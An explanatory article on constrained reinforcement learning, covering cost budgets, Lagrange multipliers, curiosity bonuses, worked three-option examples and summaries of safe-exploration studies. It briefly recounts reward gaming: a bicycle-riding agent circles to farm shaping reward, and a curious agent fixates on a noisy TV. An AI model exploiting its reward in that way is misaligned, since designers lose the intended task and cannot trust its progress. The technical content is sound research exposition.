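# Adding curiosity bonuses to reinforcement learning under a safety cost budget

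## What are a cost budget, a Lagrange multiplier and a curiosity bonus?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the total reward over an episode. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

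Researchers often add a safety limit and a curiosity bonus to this scheme. Under the safety limit, the environment returns a cost as well as a reward, and the agent has to keep its total cost within a budget. The curiosity bonus is an extra reward that the agent computes itself and receives for reaching unfamiliar states or trying unfamiliar actions. The two additions interfere with each other, because an action whose rewards the agent has never seen usually has unseen costs too. How they interfere depends largely on the weight that the training method gives to cost.

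### The cost budget

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward r for each step. The constrained version adds a cost c for each step and a limit d. Write J_r(π) for the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total cost per episode. The problem is then:

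maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Many papers multiply later rewards and costs by a discount factor slightly below 1, which leaves the structure of the problem as it is.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses a cost budget of 25 in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In the running tasks, each step has a cost of 1 if the robot moves faster than a set speed and 0 otherwise, so the budget allows an average of 25 speeding steps per episode.

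A designer could instead include safety in the reward, for example by subtracting 100 for every collision. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, objects that an agent may still choose to collide if it expects to gain more reward elsewhere than the penalty takes away. The size of the penalty determines how many collisions occur, but the designer only learns that number afterwards. With a budget, the designer states how many collisions are tolerable and the training method sets the penalty.

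The budget limits an average over episodes, so a single episode may go far beyond it. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that incurs cost 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and cost 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, yet one episode in ten costs four times the budget. They also found that, across five standard algorithms and three navigation tasks, the worst tenth of episodes cost on average between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of those policies also exceeded the budget on average, so this range overstates how much the average alone hides. An algorithm called CPO is a clearer example, because its mean cost on one task was only 19 but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Enforcing a limit in every episode is a different problem, and Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* that the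 agent must then track how close it is to a violation.

### The Lagrange multiplier

Most reinforcement learning algorithms can only maximise a single number, so the constraint has to go into the objective somehow. Suppose the agent pays λ units of reward for every unit of expected cost above d, and gets the same amount back for every unit below. Its objective becomes the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

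λ is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed policy, the worst case is the λ that makes L smallest. If the policy is within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals J_r(π). If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and L falls without limit as λ grows. A policy that maximises L in the worst case is therefore the best policy within the budget.

In practice the order is reversed. The algorithm finds the policy that maximises L for a given λ, then adjusts λ to make that maximum as small as possible. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the typical approach. It is attractive because the inner step is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. Swapping the order does not change the optimal value if policies may randomise and at least one policy stays strictly under the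 budget. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) uses these two conditions in a short proof. Under the same conditions, an optimal multiplier λ* exists and λ*(J_C − d) = 0 at the optimum, so either the best policy uses the whole budget or λ* is zero.

The training method finds λ* by small steps. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a step that lowers L moves λ in the direction of the excess cost:

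λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_C − d)).

This is the dual update. K is the step size, J_C is estimated from recent episodes, and the maximum keeps λ from going negative. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that this rule is what engineers call integral control, in which λ accumulates past excess cost and so tends to overshoot and oscillate.

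An invented example illustrates the Lagrange multiplier. In each episode, the agent chooses once among three options, A, B and C, and the cost budget is d = 0.2. The agent has tried A and B many times and C never. The last four columns of the table show the reward minus the multiplier times the cost, for different values of the multiplier.

| Option | Reward | Cost | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
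|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C (untried) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

C has the same cost as B and a lower return, so an agent with access to the whole table would never choose C. Suppose the agent picks B in a share p of episodes and A in the rest. The expected cost is p, and the expected return is (1 − p) + 3p = 1 + 2p. The budget caps p at 0.2, so the best expected return is 1.4.

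Moving from A to B adds 2 units of reward and 1 unit of cost, so the two options tie when the penalty is 2 per unit of cost. With a smaller penalty, the agent always chooses B and the expected cost is 1, five times the budget. With a larger one, it always chooses A and leaves the budget unused. The optimal multiplier is therefore λ* = 2. At this value the Lagrangian is 1 + 2p − 2(p − 0.2) = 1.4 for every p, so the mix of A and B has to be set by requiring an expected cost of exactly 0.2. The multiplier also gives the increase in the best return per unit of extra budget. For example, raising the budget from 0.2 to 0.3 would raise the best return from 1.4 to 1.6.

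Randomising between two options is also normal in larger constrained problems. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that constrained MDPs, unlike ordinary ones, can require randomised policies. With a single constraint, a mix of two deterministic policies is enough, a classical result restated in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025). Here too, the average hides the cost of individual episodes, since every episode with B incurs five times the budget.

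Suppose the dual update starts from λ = 0 with K = 0.5. The agent picks B and exceeds the cost budget by 0.8 each time, so λ rises by 0.4 per update and reaches 2 after five updates. Bista warns that a policy may violate the constraint in this way while the multiplier is still adapting.

The value of λ* can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards. Stooke and colleagues observe that multiplying all rewards by a constant multiplies λ* by the same constant. Tetteh and Fleming set the multiplier by hand for one of their controllers. They used roughly 0.06 to 0.15 in navigation, where reward values are in the tens, and 20 to 30 in the running tasks, where reward values are in the thousands.

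### Two critics

In the three-option example, every consequence is immediate. In a longer task, a left turn may lead to a collision fifty steps later, so the agent learns two functions that predict the long-term consequences of an action. The reward critic, Q_r(s, a), predicts the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The cost critic, Q_C(s, a), predicts the total future cost in the same way. Training shifts the policy towards actions with a high Q_r − λQ_C.

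A single critic trained on r − λc would also work in principle. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) builds such a baseline and notes that after a large change in λ, the network has to relearn its whole value function, which is slow. Stooke and colleagues use separate critics for reward and cost for the same reason. With two critics, λ enters only when the algorithm combines their outputs, so a change in λ takes effect immediately.

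This design is still in use. HASAC-Lag, a multi-agent method that *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines, has one critic for reward and one for expected cost, and it updates λ from the measured cost of episodes. The cost critic predicts how costly each action is, and it may be badly wrong about actions with little data. The measured costs determine λ, which sets how heavily predicted cost counts against reward. If the critic underestimates a danger, the agent encounters it, the measured cost rises and λ increases. The larger λ then penalizes every costly action more heavily, including those whose cost the critic had estimated correctly.

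### Curiosity bonuses

The Lagrange multiplier does not encourage the agent to try option C. An agent that has never tried C does not know that its reward is 0 and not, say, 10, and neither the reward nor the cost penalty includes a bonus for finding out.

A few random choices are enough to explore a problem with three options, but random exploration can fail in larger problems. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) explains that random action sequences find rewards when rewards are dense, but may never find any when they are sparse, which leaves the agent with nothing to learn from. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play. A cost budget can make this worse, because collisions produce cost signals from the first episodes onwards, and an agent that has received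 many costs and no rewards has an incentive to stand still.

The remedy is a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for novelty. The agent maximises r + ηb, where r is the task reward, b the curiosity bonus and η the bonus weight. This notation is adapted slightly from *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025). Most of the many formulas for b belong to one of three families.

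**Visit counts.** The agent counts how often it has taken action a in state s and receives a bonus b = 1/√N(s, a), where N(s, a) is that count. The bonus is 1 after one visit, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after a hundred. The formula uses a square root because the uncertainty of an estimate shrinks at that rate as observations accumulate. Exact counts are useless when states are images, because almost no image occurs twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) replaced them with pseudo-counts in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*. They train a model that assigns each state a probability, and compare the probability ρ before one more sighting of the state with the probability ρ′ after it. If the model behaved like a table of counts, with N̂ sightings in n̂ observations, ρ would equal N̂/n̂ and ρ′ would equal (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1). Solving for N̂ gives N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′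 − ρ). A state whose probability jumps after a single sighting therefore gets a low count and a high bonus. With this bonus, an agent learned to move through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, most of which earlier agents had failed to explore.

**Prediction error.** Neural networks predict badly on inputs unlike their training data, so their prediction error can measure novelty. A bonus based on error in predicting the next state has a well-known defect called the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent sits in front of a screen of random static because the static is impossible to predict. Burda and colleagues avoid much of this problem with random network distillation.

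1. Create a neural network with random weights, the target, and never train it. It turns each observation into a list of numbers.
2. Create another network, the predictor, with an output of the same length.
3. For each observation the agent reaches, run both networks and pay the squared distance between their outputs as the bonus.
4. Train the predictor on these observations to reproduce the target's output.

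The predictor becomes accurate on familiar observations and stays inaccurate elsewhere. The target always gives the same output for the same observation, so randomness in the environment no longer makes that output unpredictable. The best agents with this bonus often found 22 of the 24 rooms. However, *URLB* (2021), a benchmark for learning without task rewards, lists random network distillation among the methods that can suffer from the noisy-TV problem. This is probably because a screen of static keeps producing images that the predictor has not been trained on.

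*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) uses a **disagreement** bonus, which is the variance among five models' predictions of the next state. Each model starts from different weights and trains on a different random sample of the data. If the next state is a fair coin flip, coded as 0 or 1, all five models eventually predict 0.5, so their disagreement falls close to zero while the squared prediction error remains at 0.25. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the idealised limit of infinitely wide networks, the expected error of random network distillation matches the variance of an ensemble's predictions, up to a constant factor. This result may not hold for networks of practical size.

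The families therefore differ in whether the bonus fades. A count bonus shrinks with every visit by definition. Disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, so it fades even where the environment is random. Caron and colleagues prove a related result for information gain, the amount by which an observation narrows down the agent's beliefs about its environment. This bonus converges to zero as data accumulate, provided the agent's initial beliefs do not exclude the truth and some technical conditions hold. They also show that the expected information gain of an ensemble is a measure of disagreement. A bonus based on the error in predicting the next state is not guaranteed to fade in a random environment. Random network distillation lies in between, because its bonus fades on familiar observations but may persist if the agent keeps encountering new ones.

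Burda and colleagues note that a fading bonus makes the reward nonstationary, since the same action in the same state gets a smaller reward late in training than early on. They also divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its returns to keep its scale steady. This can leave the bonus high after the raw error has shrunk. A bonus also fades only where the agent goes. If the penalty on cost keeps the agent away from option C, the visit count for C stays at zero and its bonus stays at the maximum.

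## Where can the bonus enter the problem, and what does each place change?

Most methods that use a curiosity bonus in a constrained MDP add it to the task reward. The bonus can also replace the task reward, or serve as the objective while the task return is constrained to stay above a minimum. A recent driving system leaves the reward unchanged and uses curiosity to adjust a safety threshold. In the table, J_b(π) is the expected total bonus per episode under policy π.

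| Role of curiosity | Problem | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the task reward | maximise J_r + ηJ_b subject to J_C ≤ d | the cost budget |
| Whole objective | maximise J_b subject to J_C ≤ d | the cost budget |
| Objective above a return floor R | maximise J_b subject to J_r ≥ R | the task return |
| Adjusts a safety threshold | maximise J_r under a safety limit; a backup controller takes over when estimated risk exceeds a threshold that depends on curiosity | behaviour at each step, if the backup is competent |

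### Adding the bonus to the task reward

When the agent maximises J_r + ηJ_b, the bonus cannot change which policies are within budget. The proof is short.

1. J_C(π) is the average total cost of the episodes that π produces. The probability of an episode depends on the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment's transitions. Neither r nor b appears in it.
2. The set of policies with J_C(π) ≤ d is therefore the same for every η and every bonus formula.
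3. An exact solution has to come from this set, so it respects the budget however large the bonus is.

However, the bonus can change what the agent uses the cost budget for. In the three-option example, suppose the bonus is 1 for the untried option C and 0 for A and B, and the agent's estimates for C are correct. C is then worth η. The budget of 0.2 allows B or C in one episode out of five. With η below 3, the agent uses the whole budget on B and its task return is 1.4. With η = 4, C is worth more than B at the same cost, so the agent uses the whole budget on C and its task return falls to 0.8. The expected cost is 0.2 in both cases, but λ* rises from 2 to 3 because moving from A to C now adds 3 units of reward per unit of cost.

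Caron and colleagues describe the added bonus as the regularised form of another constrained problem, in which the agent maximises task return subject to a minimum amount of exploration. On this reading, η is a trade-off weight like λ, and it sets how much task reward the agent will give up for one unit of bonus. The designer only learns the effect of a given η after trying it, as with a fixed penalty for collisions.

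The feasible-set argument applies to the exact solution of a fully specified problem, not to the policies the agent follows during training. If λ starts at 0 and the bonus stays at η = 4, the agent at first picks C every time and incurs five times the permitted cost. With the earlier step size of 0.5, the dual update needs eight steps to make C unattractive, compared with five steps to make B unattractive when there is no bonus.

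Estimation error is another gap. The bonus is highest where the cost critic has the least data, so it can draw the policy toward actions whose cost is underestimated. Suppose the critic wrongly predicts that C has zero cost. Without a bonus the mistake is harmless, because C's reward of 0 is lower than A's reward of 1. With η = 2, C looks better than A and equally safe. The best policy under these estimates picks B in 20% of episodes and C in the other 80%, for a predicted cost of 0.2 and an actual cost of 1.

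Finally, the budget covers only the costs that the designer included in c. In the running tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, c counts only speeding, so a robot that damages its joints at low speed stays within budget. A novelty bonus makes the agent more likely to reach states that nobody considered when defining c.

### Bonuses that cancel out

There is one kind of added reward that leaves the exact solution alone. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recalls a well-known failure in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal. It rode in circles and collected the extra reward repeatedly. Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

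F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains the potential of a state on arrival and loses it again on departure. Over T steps, the discounted sum of F is γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), because everything in between cancels. The first term is zero if final states have zero potential, and it vanishes in an endless task if Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. Only −Φ(s_0) remains, and the policy has no influence on the starting state. The extra reward therefore shifts the expected return of every policy by the same constant, −k.

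This also settles what happens under a cost budget. The Lagrangian becomes

J_r(π) − k − λ(J_C(π) − d).

Adding the bonus doesn't change which policies maximise the Lagrangian at each λ. It lowers the maximum by k at every λ, so λ*, the λ with the smallest maximum, is unchanged, and so are the optimal policies. The proof requires the bonus and the return to use the same discount factor γ, but the cost can use a different one.

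The classical result assumes a fixed Φ, but curiosity bonuses change during training. According to Bahrpeyma, later work has extended the result to potentials that vary over time and to wider classes of rewards. These extensions still don't cover an ordinary curiosity bonus, because the agent gains it on reaching a new state and never has to give it back.

Deducting any such bonus at the end of the episode converts it to potential-based shaping, whether it comes from visit counts, prediction error or disagreement. If the agent received b_t at step t, a deduction of Σ γ^(t−T) b_t at the final step T brings the discounted total to zero. The potential is the bonus accumulated so far, with the running total multiplied by 1/γ at each step.

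With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the conversion requires a deduction of about 23,000 at the last step to cancel a bonus of 1 at the first. The reward critic has to predict this deduction, which it can only do if its input includes a record of the bonuses already received. The cancellation also fails if the training code rescales the bonus between adding and deducting it, as it might with a running estimate of the standard deviation.

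The conversion also removes the lasting incentive to explore. In the three-option example, the episode ends after one choice, so every option has a net bonus of zero and C is no more attractive than before. In longer tasks, a converted bonus can still help by guiding the agent before the critic has learned to predict the deduction.

### The bonus as the whole objective

An agent can also maximise J_b alone within the budget. The set of permitted policies is again unchanged, and in the three-option example the agent picks C in one episode out of five at any positive bonus weight. This produces a policy for collecting data, and a later phase has to learn the task from that data.

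*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) is an early study of exploration under a safety constraint. Its objective is task reward plus a bonus, so it becomes pure exploration only when the task reward is zero or constant. The experiments, however, measure only how much the agent explores.

Their safety constraint concerns mistakes that the agent cannot undo. A policy is safe at level δ if, when it is stopped at a random moment, the agent can return to its starting state with probability at least δ. This is equivalent to a cost of 1 for failing to return and a budget of 1 − δ. The agent must have a single return policy that works often enough across all the environments it considers possible. If it knows there is a way back but not which of two routes is open, it cannot rely on being able to return. Moldovan and Abbeel also show that safety is a property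 of policies, not of individual states or actions, since an action may be safe to take occasionally but disastrous to repeat.

They prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient exact method is known or expected. Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check:

1. It finds a return policy and calculates, for each state, a lower bound on the probability of getting home. Uncertainty about the environment reduces this bound.
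2. It solves a constrained MDP that maximises reward plus bonus while keeping the average bound, minus a correction for uncertainty on the way out, at δ or above.
3. It takes one action, updates its beliefs and repeats the calculation.

In a simulation, a rover used the algorithm to explore a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to leave. The measure of exploration was the reduction in uncertainty (entropy) about the heights of the terrain.

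| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No constraint | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. A simpler constraint, which used the average transition probabilities and ignored the uncertainty around them, did as badly as no constraint, even at δ = 0.98. At that level, the full method took about 6 seconds of planning per step, compared with 1.6 seconds for unconstrained exploration.

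These results come from a single map and depend on the type of danger. A trapped rover cannot explore further, so the safety constraint also protects exploration. Many other safety violations don't stop exploration. For example, a robot that exceeds a speed limit can keep exploring, and enforcing the limit may only make it explore more slowly.

### Requiring a minimum task return

A bonus added to the task reward can distract the agent from its task. Several methods address this by treating the task return as a constraint.

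*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) sets the floor on task return at the best achievable value. Its method, EIPO, maximises J_r + ηJ_b among the policies that reach this floor. If α is the multiplier for this constraint, the agent trains on (1 + α)r + ηb. The bonus's weight relative to the task reward is therefore η/(1 + α), which falls as α rises.

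The best achievable return is unknown, so EIPO substitutes the return of a second policy, the task policy, which is trained on task reward alone. EIPO alternates between training the task policy on episodes that the mixed policy collects and training the mixed policy on episodes that the task policy collects. After both updates, α rises if the mixed policy has the lower task return and falls if it has the higher. At an exact solution, the bonus could only break ties between policies with the same optimal task return. In practice, the bonus is useful during training, when the mixed policy may find rewards that the task policy would have missed.

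Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games with at least five runs per game, using random network distillation as the bonus. They estimated the probability that each method scores higher than an agent trained on task reward alone. The probability for ordinary random network distillation was 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.52, so across all games the bonus was as likely to lower scores as to raise them. For EIPO it was 0.65, with an interval of 0.62 to 0.67. EIPO also had a 0.59 probability of beating a bonus whose weight declined linearly on a fixed schedule.

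EIPO's advantage probably comes mainly from games in which the bonus is a distraction. In games where random network distillation already helped, EIPO had a mean normalised score of 436 (confidence interval 109 to 875) and the ordinary bonus had 385 (86 to 757), so the intervals largely overlap. The multiplier α rose during training in most games, which shifted weight towards the task. In some games, such as *Carnival*, α fell late in training and the score then jumped. A preliminary test with a different curiosity bonus gave less consistent gains.

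*Constrained Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIM, which moves the task reward from the objective into a constraint. CIM maximises the bonus return J_b subject to J_r ≥ R, where J_r is the task return and R is the highest task return of any earlier policy. The constraint's multiplier rises whenever the current task return is below R, and the bonus weight is 1 divided by this multiplier, capped at 1. Most updates do not set a new record, so the multiplier tends to grow and the bonus tends to lose influence.

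The table shows the average task return on four simulated tasks with sparse rewards.

| Task | Constant bonus weight of 1 | CIM |
|---|---|---|
| Running (HalfCheetah) | 0.27 | 1 |
| Walking (Ant) | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Standing up (Humanoid) | 0.18 | 1 |
| Navigation (GridWorld) | 0.01 | 1 |

A constant weight of 1 is a weak baseline, because any reduction in the bonus might have improved on it. Zheng and colleagues also compared CIM with linearly and exponentially declining weights in two mazes. CIM did better there too, especially in the simpler maze. In that maze, agents with a constant or linearly declining weight sometimes reached the target early in training but were later distracted from it.

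An algorithm can also enforce a return floor without a multiplier. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) requires each new policy to match the task return of a reference policy, such as the previous one. Its update follows the smaller of two quantities, the improvement on the task and the amount by which novelty exceeds a target. Novelty therefore affects the update only where the task improvement is the larger of the two. The method then gradually raises the novelty target, using episodes that also did well on the task.

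EIPO, CIM and the method by Son and colleagues constrain task return, and none of them includes a safety cost. In the three-option example, EIPO's constraint would require a return of 3, so the agent would have to choose B in every episode and incur a cost five times the budget.

A designer could impose both constraints, and maximise J_b subject to J_r ≥ R and J_C ≤ d. Moldovan and Abbeel already noted that their framework allows a minimum expected reward alongside a safety constraint, although their experiments use only the requirement to return home. With multipliers α and λ, the Lagrangian is

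J_b + α(J_r − R) − λ(J_C − d).

Dividing by α expresses the bonus and the cost in units of task reward. One unit of bonus is then worth 1/α, and one unit of cost carries a penalty of λ/α. If α rises because the agent is neglecting its task, this penalty falls unless λ rises too.

The choice of R also becomes a safety issue. Suppose an agent uses CIM's rule and starts with no penalty on cost. It chooses B, reaches a return of 3 and sets R = 3. The best possible return within the cost budget is 1.4, so the two constraints cannot both be met and both multipliers grow without limit. To avoid this, R should be set using only policies that stayed within budget.

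Even a feasible floor can be too strict. With R = 1.4, the only permitted policy is the original mix of A and B, so the agent never tries C. With R = 1.3, the agent can try C in one episode out of 30 by choosing B less often to keep the expected cost at 0.2. The combined formulation lets the designer state directly how much task return the agent may sacrifice for exploration.

### Letting curiosity move a safety threshold

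In all the methods so far, curiosity draws the agent towards the unfamiliar. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to make the agent more cautious. Its system, SAGE, learns a model that predicts the next state and the safety cost of an action, and computes two signals from that model. "Fear" is a weighted average of the predicted cost and the model's uncertainty. "Curiosity" is the error in the model's prediction of the next state.

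An expert controller takes over when fear exceeds a threshold τ, which is set as follows:

τ = τ_max − ρ(C)(τ_max − τ_min).

Here C is the curiosity signal and ρ(C) rescales it relative to its recent values. In an invented example, τ_max is 0.8, τ_min is 0.4 and fear is 0.5. On a familiar road, with ρ = 0, the threshold is 0.8, so the agent keeps driving. In a very unfamiliar situation, with ρ = 1, the threshold drops to 0.4, so the expert takes over. The agent later learns by imitating the expert's actions.

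Curiosity is not part of the reward, so it cannot divert the agent from its task as an added bonus can. The system's Lagrange multiplier applies to average fear, which includes both uncertainty and predicted cost. The threshold also acts at every step during training, unlike a budget on average cost.

Hu and colleagues tested SAGE on driving scenarios based on recorded traffic, in which they made other vehicles behave more dangerously. Across 100 test scenarios, SAGE collided in 13.2% of cases, compared with 43.8% for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and 29.0% for an earlier method that also learns to predict danger. These figures compare complete systems, and SAGE also learns from expert interventions, so they do not isolate the effect of the moving threshold.

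The scheme has two likely weaknesses. Because SAGE rescales curiosity relative to recent values, a long stretch of equally unfamiliar road may gradually count as normal and raise the threshold again. The backup expert also has to be competent where the agent is not. When Hu and colleagues moved their agent to a new route, the expert was a policy they had already trained on that route. On a road that is also new to the expert, a lower threshold would lead to more interventions but not necessarily safer driving.

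## How large may the bonus be relative to the multiplier?

In the three-option example, A is free of cost, while B and the untried C each cost 1 under a budget of 0.2. Suppose C has a weighted bonus x = ηb and the other two have none. At multiplier λ, A is worth 1, B is worth 3 − λ and C is worth x − λ. B and C cost the same, so the agent prefers whichever has the larger reward. To keep the agent within budget, λ has to rise until that option is worth no more than A:

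λ* = max(3, x) − 1.

| Weighted bonus x | λ* | Costly option in use | Task return | Task return plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | B | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | B | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3 | C | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4 | C | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 9 | C | 0.8 | 2.8 |

The expected cost is 0.2 in every row. Once x passes 3 and C replaces B, a larger bonus changes only the multiplier needed to enforce the best policy, not the policy itself.

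An exact solution stays within budget at any x, but practical methods start λ at a set value, update it with a set step size, and often cap it. A bonus is too large when it pushes λ* beyond what these settings can handle.

The switching point depends on how much each option gains over A per unit of cost. B gains 2 per unit, which is also the value of λ* without a bonus. The agent switches its budget to a novel option when that option's gain per unit of cost, including the bonus, exceeds 2. If C had a cost of 0.5, the agent could choose it twice as often within the same budget and would switch at x = 2.

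A bonus for harmless novelty has the opposite effect and lowers the multiplier. If C had no safety cost and x were between 1 and 3, C would replace A as the safe choice, and λ* would be 3 − x. At x = 2, the multiplier would fall from 2 to 1 because the agent would lose less reward, including the bonus, by giving up B. The task return would still fall from 1.4 to 0.6.

### A bound on the optimal multiplier

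A designer who knows one safe policy can bound λ*, even in a realistic task where its exact value is unknown. Let J(π) = J_r(π) + ηJ_b(π) be the total return of a policy π, and let J* be the best total return within the budget. Let π_s be a policy with expected cost d − ξ, where ξ > 0 is its safety slack.

1. At λ*, the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies is J*.
2. The safe policy cannot exceed that value, so J(π_s) − λ*(J_C(π_s) − d) ≤ J*.
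3. The bracket equals −ξ, which gives J(π_s) + λ*ξ ≤ J*.
4. Therefore λ* ≤ (J* − J(π_s))/ξ.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove this for an ordinary reward in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*. The proof also holds for a reward that includes a bonus, as long as the bonus for each state and action stays fixed. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* contains the same proof for a cost budget. All returns in that paper lie between 0 and 1, so the bound simplifies to 1/ξ.

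In the example, always choosing A is a safe policy with a return of 1 and a slack of 0.2. At x = 5 the best total return is 1.8, so the bound is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Without a bonus, the bound is 0.4/0.2 = 2. Each bound equals the corresponding λ* because A is one of the best choices at λ*. A safe policy with less slack gives a looser bound. For instance, choosing B in one episode out of ten has a return of 1.2 and a slack of 0.1, so at x = 5 the bound is 0.6/0.1 = 6.

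The designer rarely knows J* either, but can replace it with something larger. Let J_r* be the best task return within the budget, and let B_max be the largest expected bonus per episode, before weighting, that any policy within the budget can collect. If bonuses are never negative, then

λ* ≤ (J_r* − J_r(π_s) + ηB_max)/ξ.

Each extra unit of expected bonus can therefore raise the bound on the multiplier by 1/ξ, which is 5 when the slack ξ is 0.2. In the example, the agent can choose C in at most one episode out of five, so B_max is 0.2. At η = 5, the cruder bound is (0.4 + 1)/0.2 = 7, while the multiplier's true value is 4.

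A familiar safe policy usually collects little bonus because the agent has already seen most of what that policy does. The bonus then raises the best total return but adds little to the safe policy's return, so the gap between them in the numerator widens.

### Caps on the multiplier

Many algorithms keep λ below a fixed cap, partly for stability. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) trained vehicle controllers with two Lagrangian methods and found that a fast-growing multiplier led to exploding gradients and violent oscillations in the critic's error. The experiments used a single random seed, so they cannot show how often this happens.

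A cap on λ that is high enough without a bonus may be too low with one. Suppose the cap is 3, which is safe without the bonus because λ* is only 2. If x = 5, then even with λ at the cap, A is worth 1, B 0 and C 2, so the agent always chooses C. The expected cost is 1, five times the budget. The dual update can't raise λ above 3, so the violation continues as long as the bonus stays at 5.

*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB* shows that no policy can beat the best policy within the budget by more than λ* per unit of excess cost. Always choosing C reaches this limit. It raises the total return by 3.2, from 1.8 to 5, for an excess cost of 0.8, or 4 units of return per unit of excess cost. At the cap, the penalty is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, so the agent accepts it because it is still 0.8 better off.

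The bound from the previous section shows how to choose η for a given cap. To keep λ* at or below λ_max, it is enough that

η ≤ (λ_max ξ − (J_r* − J_r(π_s)))/B_max.

With a cap of 3, this gives η ≤ (0.6 − 0.4)/0.2 = 1. λ* only reaches 3 at η = 4, so the rule is safe but four times stricter than necessary. If the right-hand side is negative, the bound doesn't guarantee that the cap is high enough even without a bonus.

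Theoretical work uses similar bounds to set the cap. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) requires λ_max to be at least H/Ξ, where H is the number of steps in an episode and Ξ is the slack, assuming the reward per step lies between 0 and 1. For an episode of 1,000 steps and a slack of 5, the cap must be at least 200. If a bonus can raise the reward per step to 3, by the same reasoning the cap must be at least 600. A cap of 200 might still work, but the proof would no longer cover it.

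Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, treat an added reward explicitly. They add a random amount of up to ω to each reward so that every state has one clearly best action. Their bound on λ* is then

2(1 + ω)/(ζ(1 − γ)),

where ζ is the slack. They set the cap to twice this value. In their algorithm ω is tiny, so the added reward hardly matters. A curiosity bonus can be much larger. With γ = 0.99 and a slack of 1, the bound is 200 for ω = 0 and 1,200 for ω = 5.

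The cap should also be well above λ*. In the analysis by Buckley and colleagues, the number of updates includes the factor 1 + 1/(U − λ*)², where U is the cap. If a bonus raises λ* from 2 to 4, this factor rises from 1.1 to 2 when U = 5, but from 1.2 to 101 when U = 4.1. A cap just above the new λ* may therefore be valid in principle but make the guarantee useless.

Designers often find the cap by experiment. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that adapt to a new task from the episodes in their input. For each environment, it tests fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and sets the cap at the largest value up to which the average final return stays above 75% of the return at λ = 0. The caps are 1 in a small maze called DarkRoom, 10 in two of the four robot tasks and 30 in the other two. On the training tasks, the average multiplier peaked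 at 25% to 46% of the cap.

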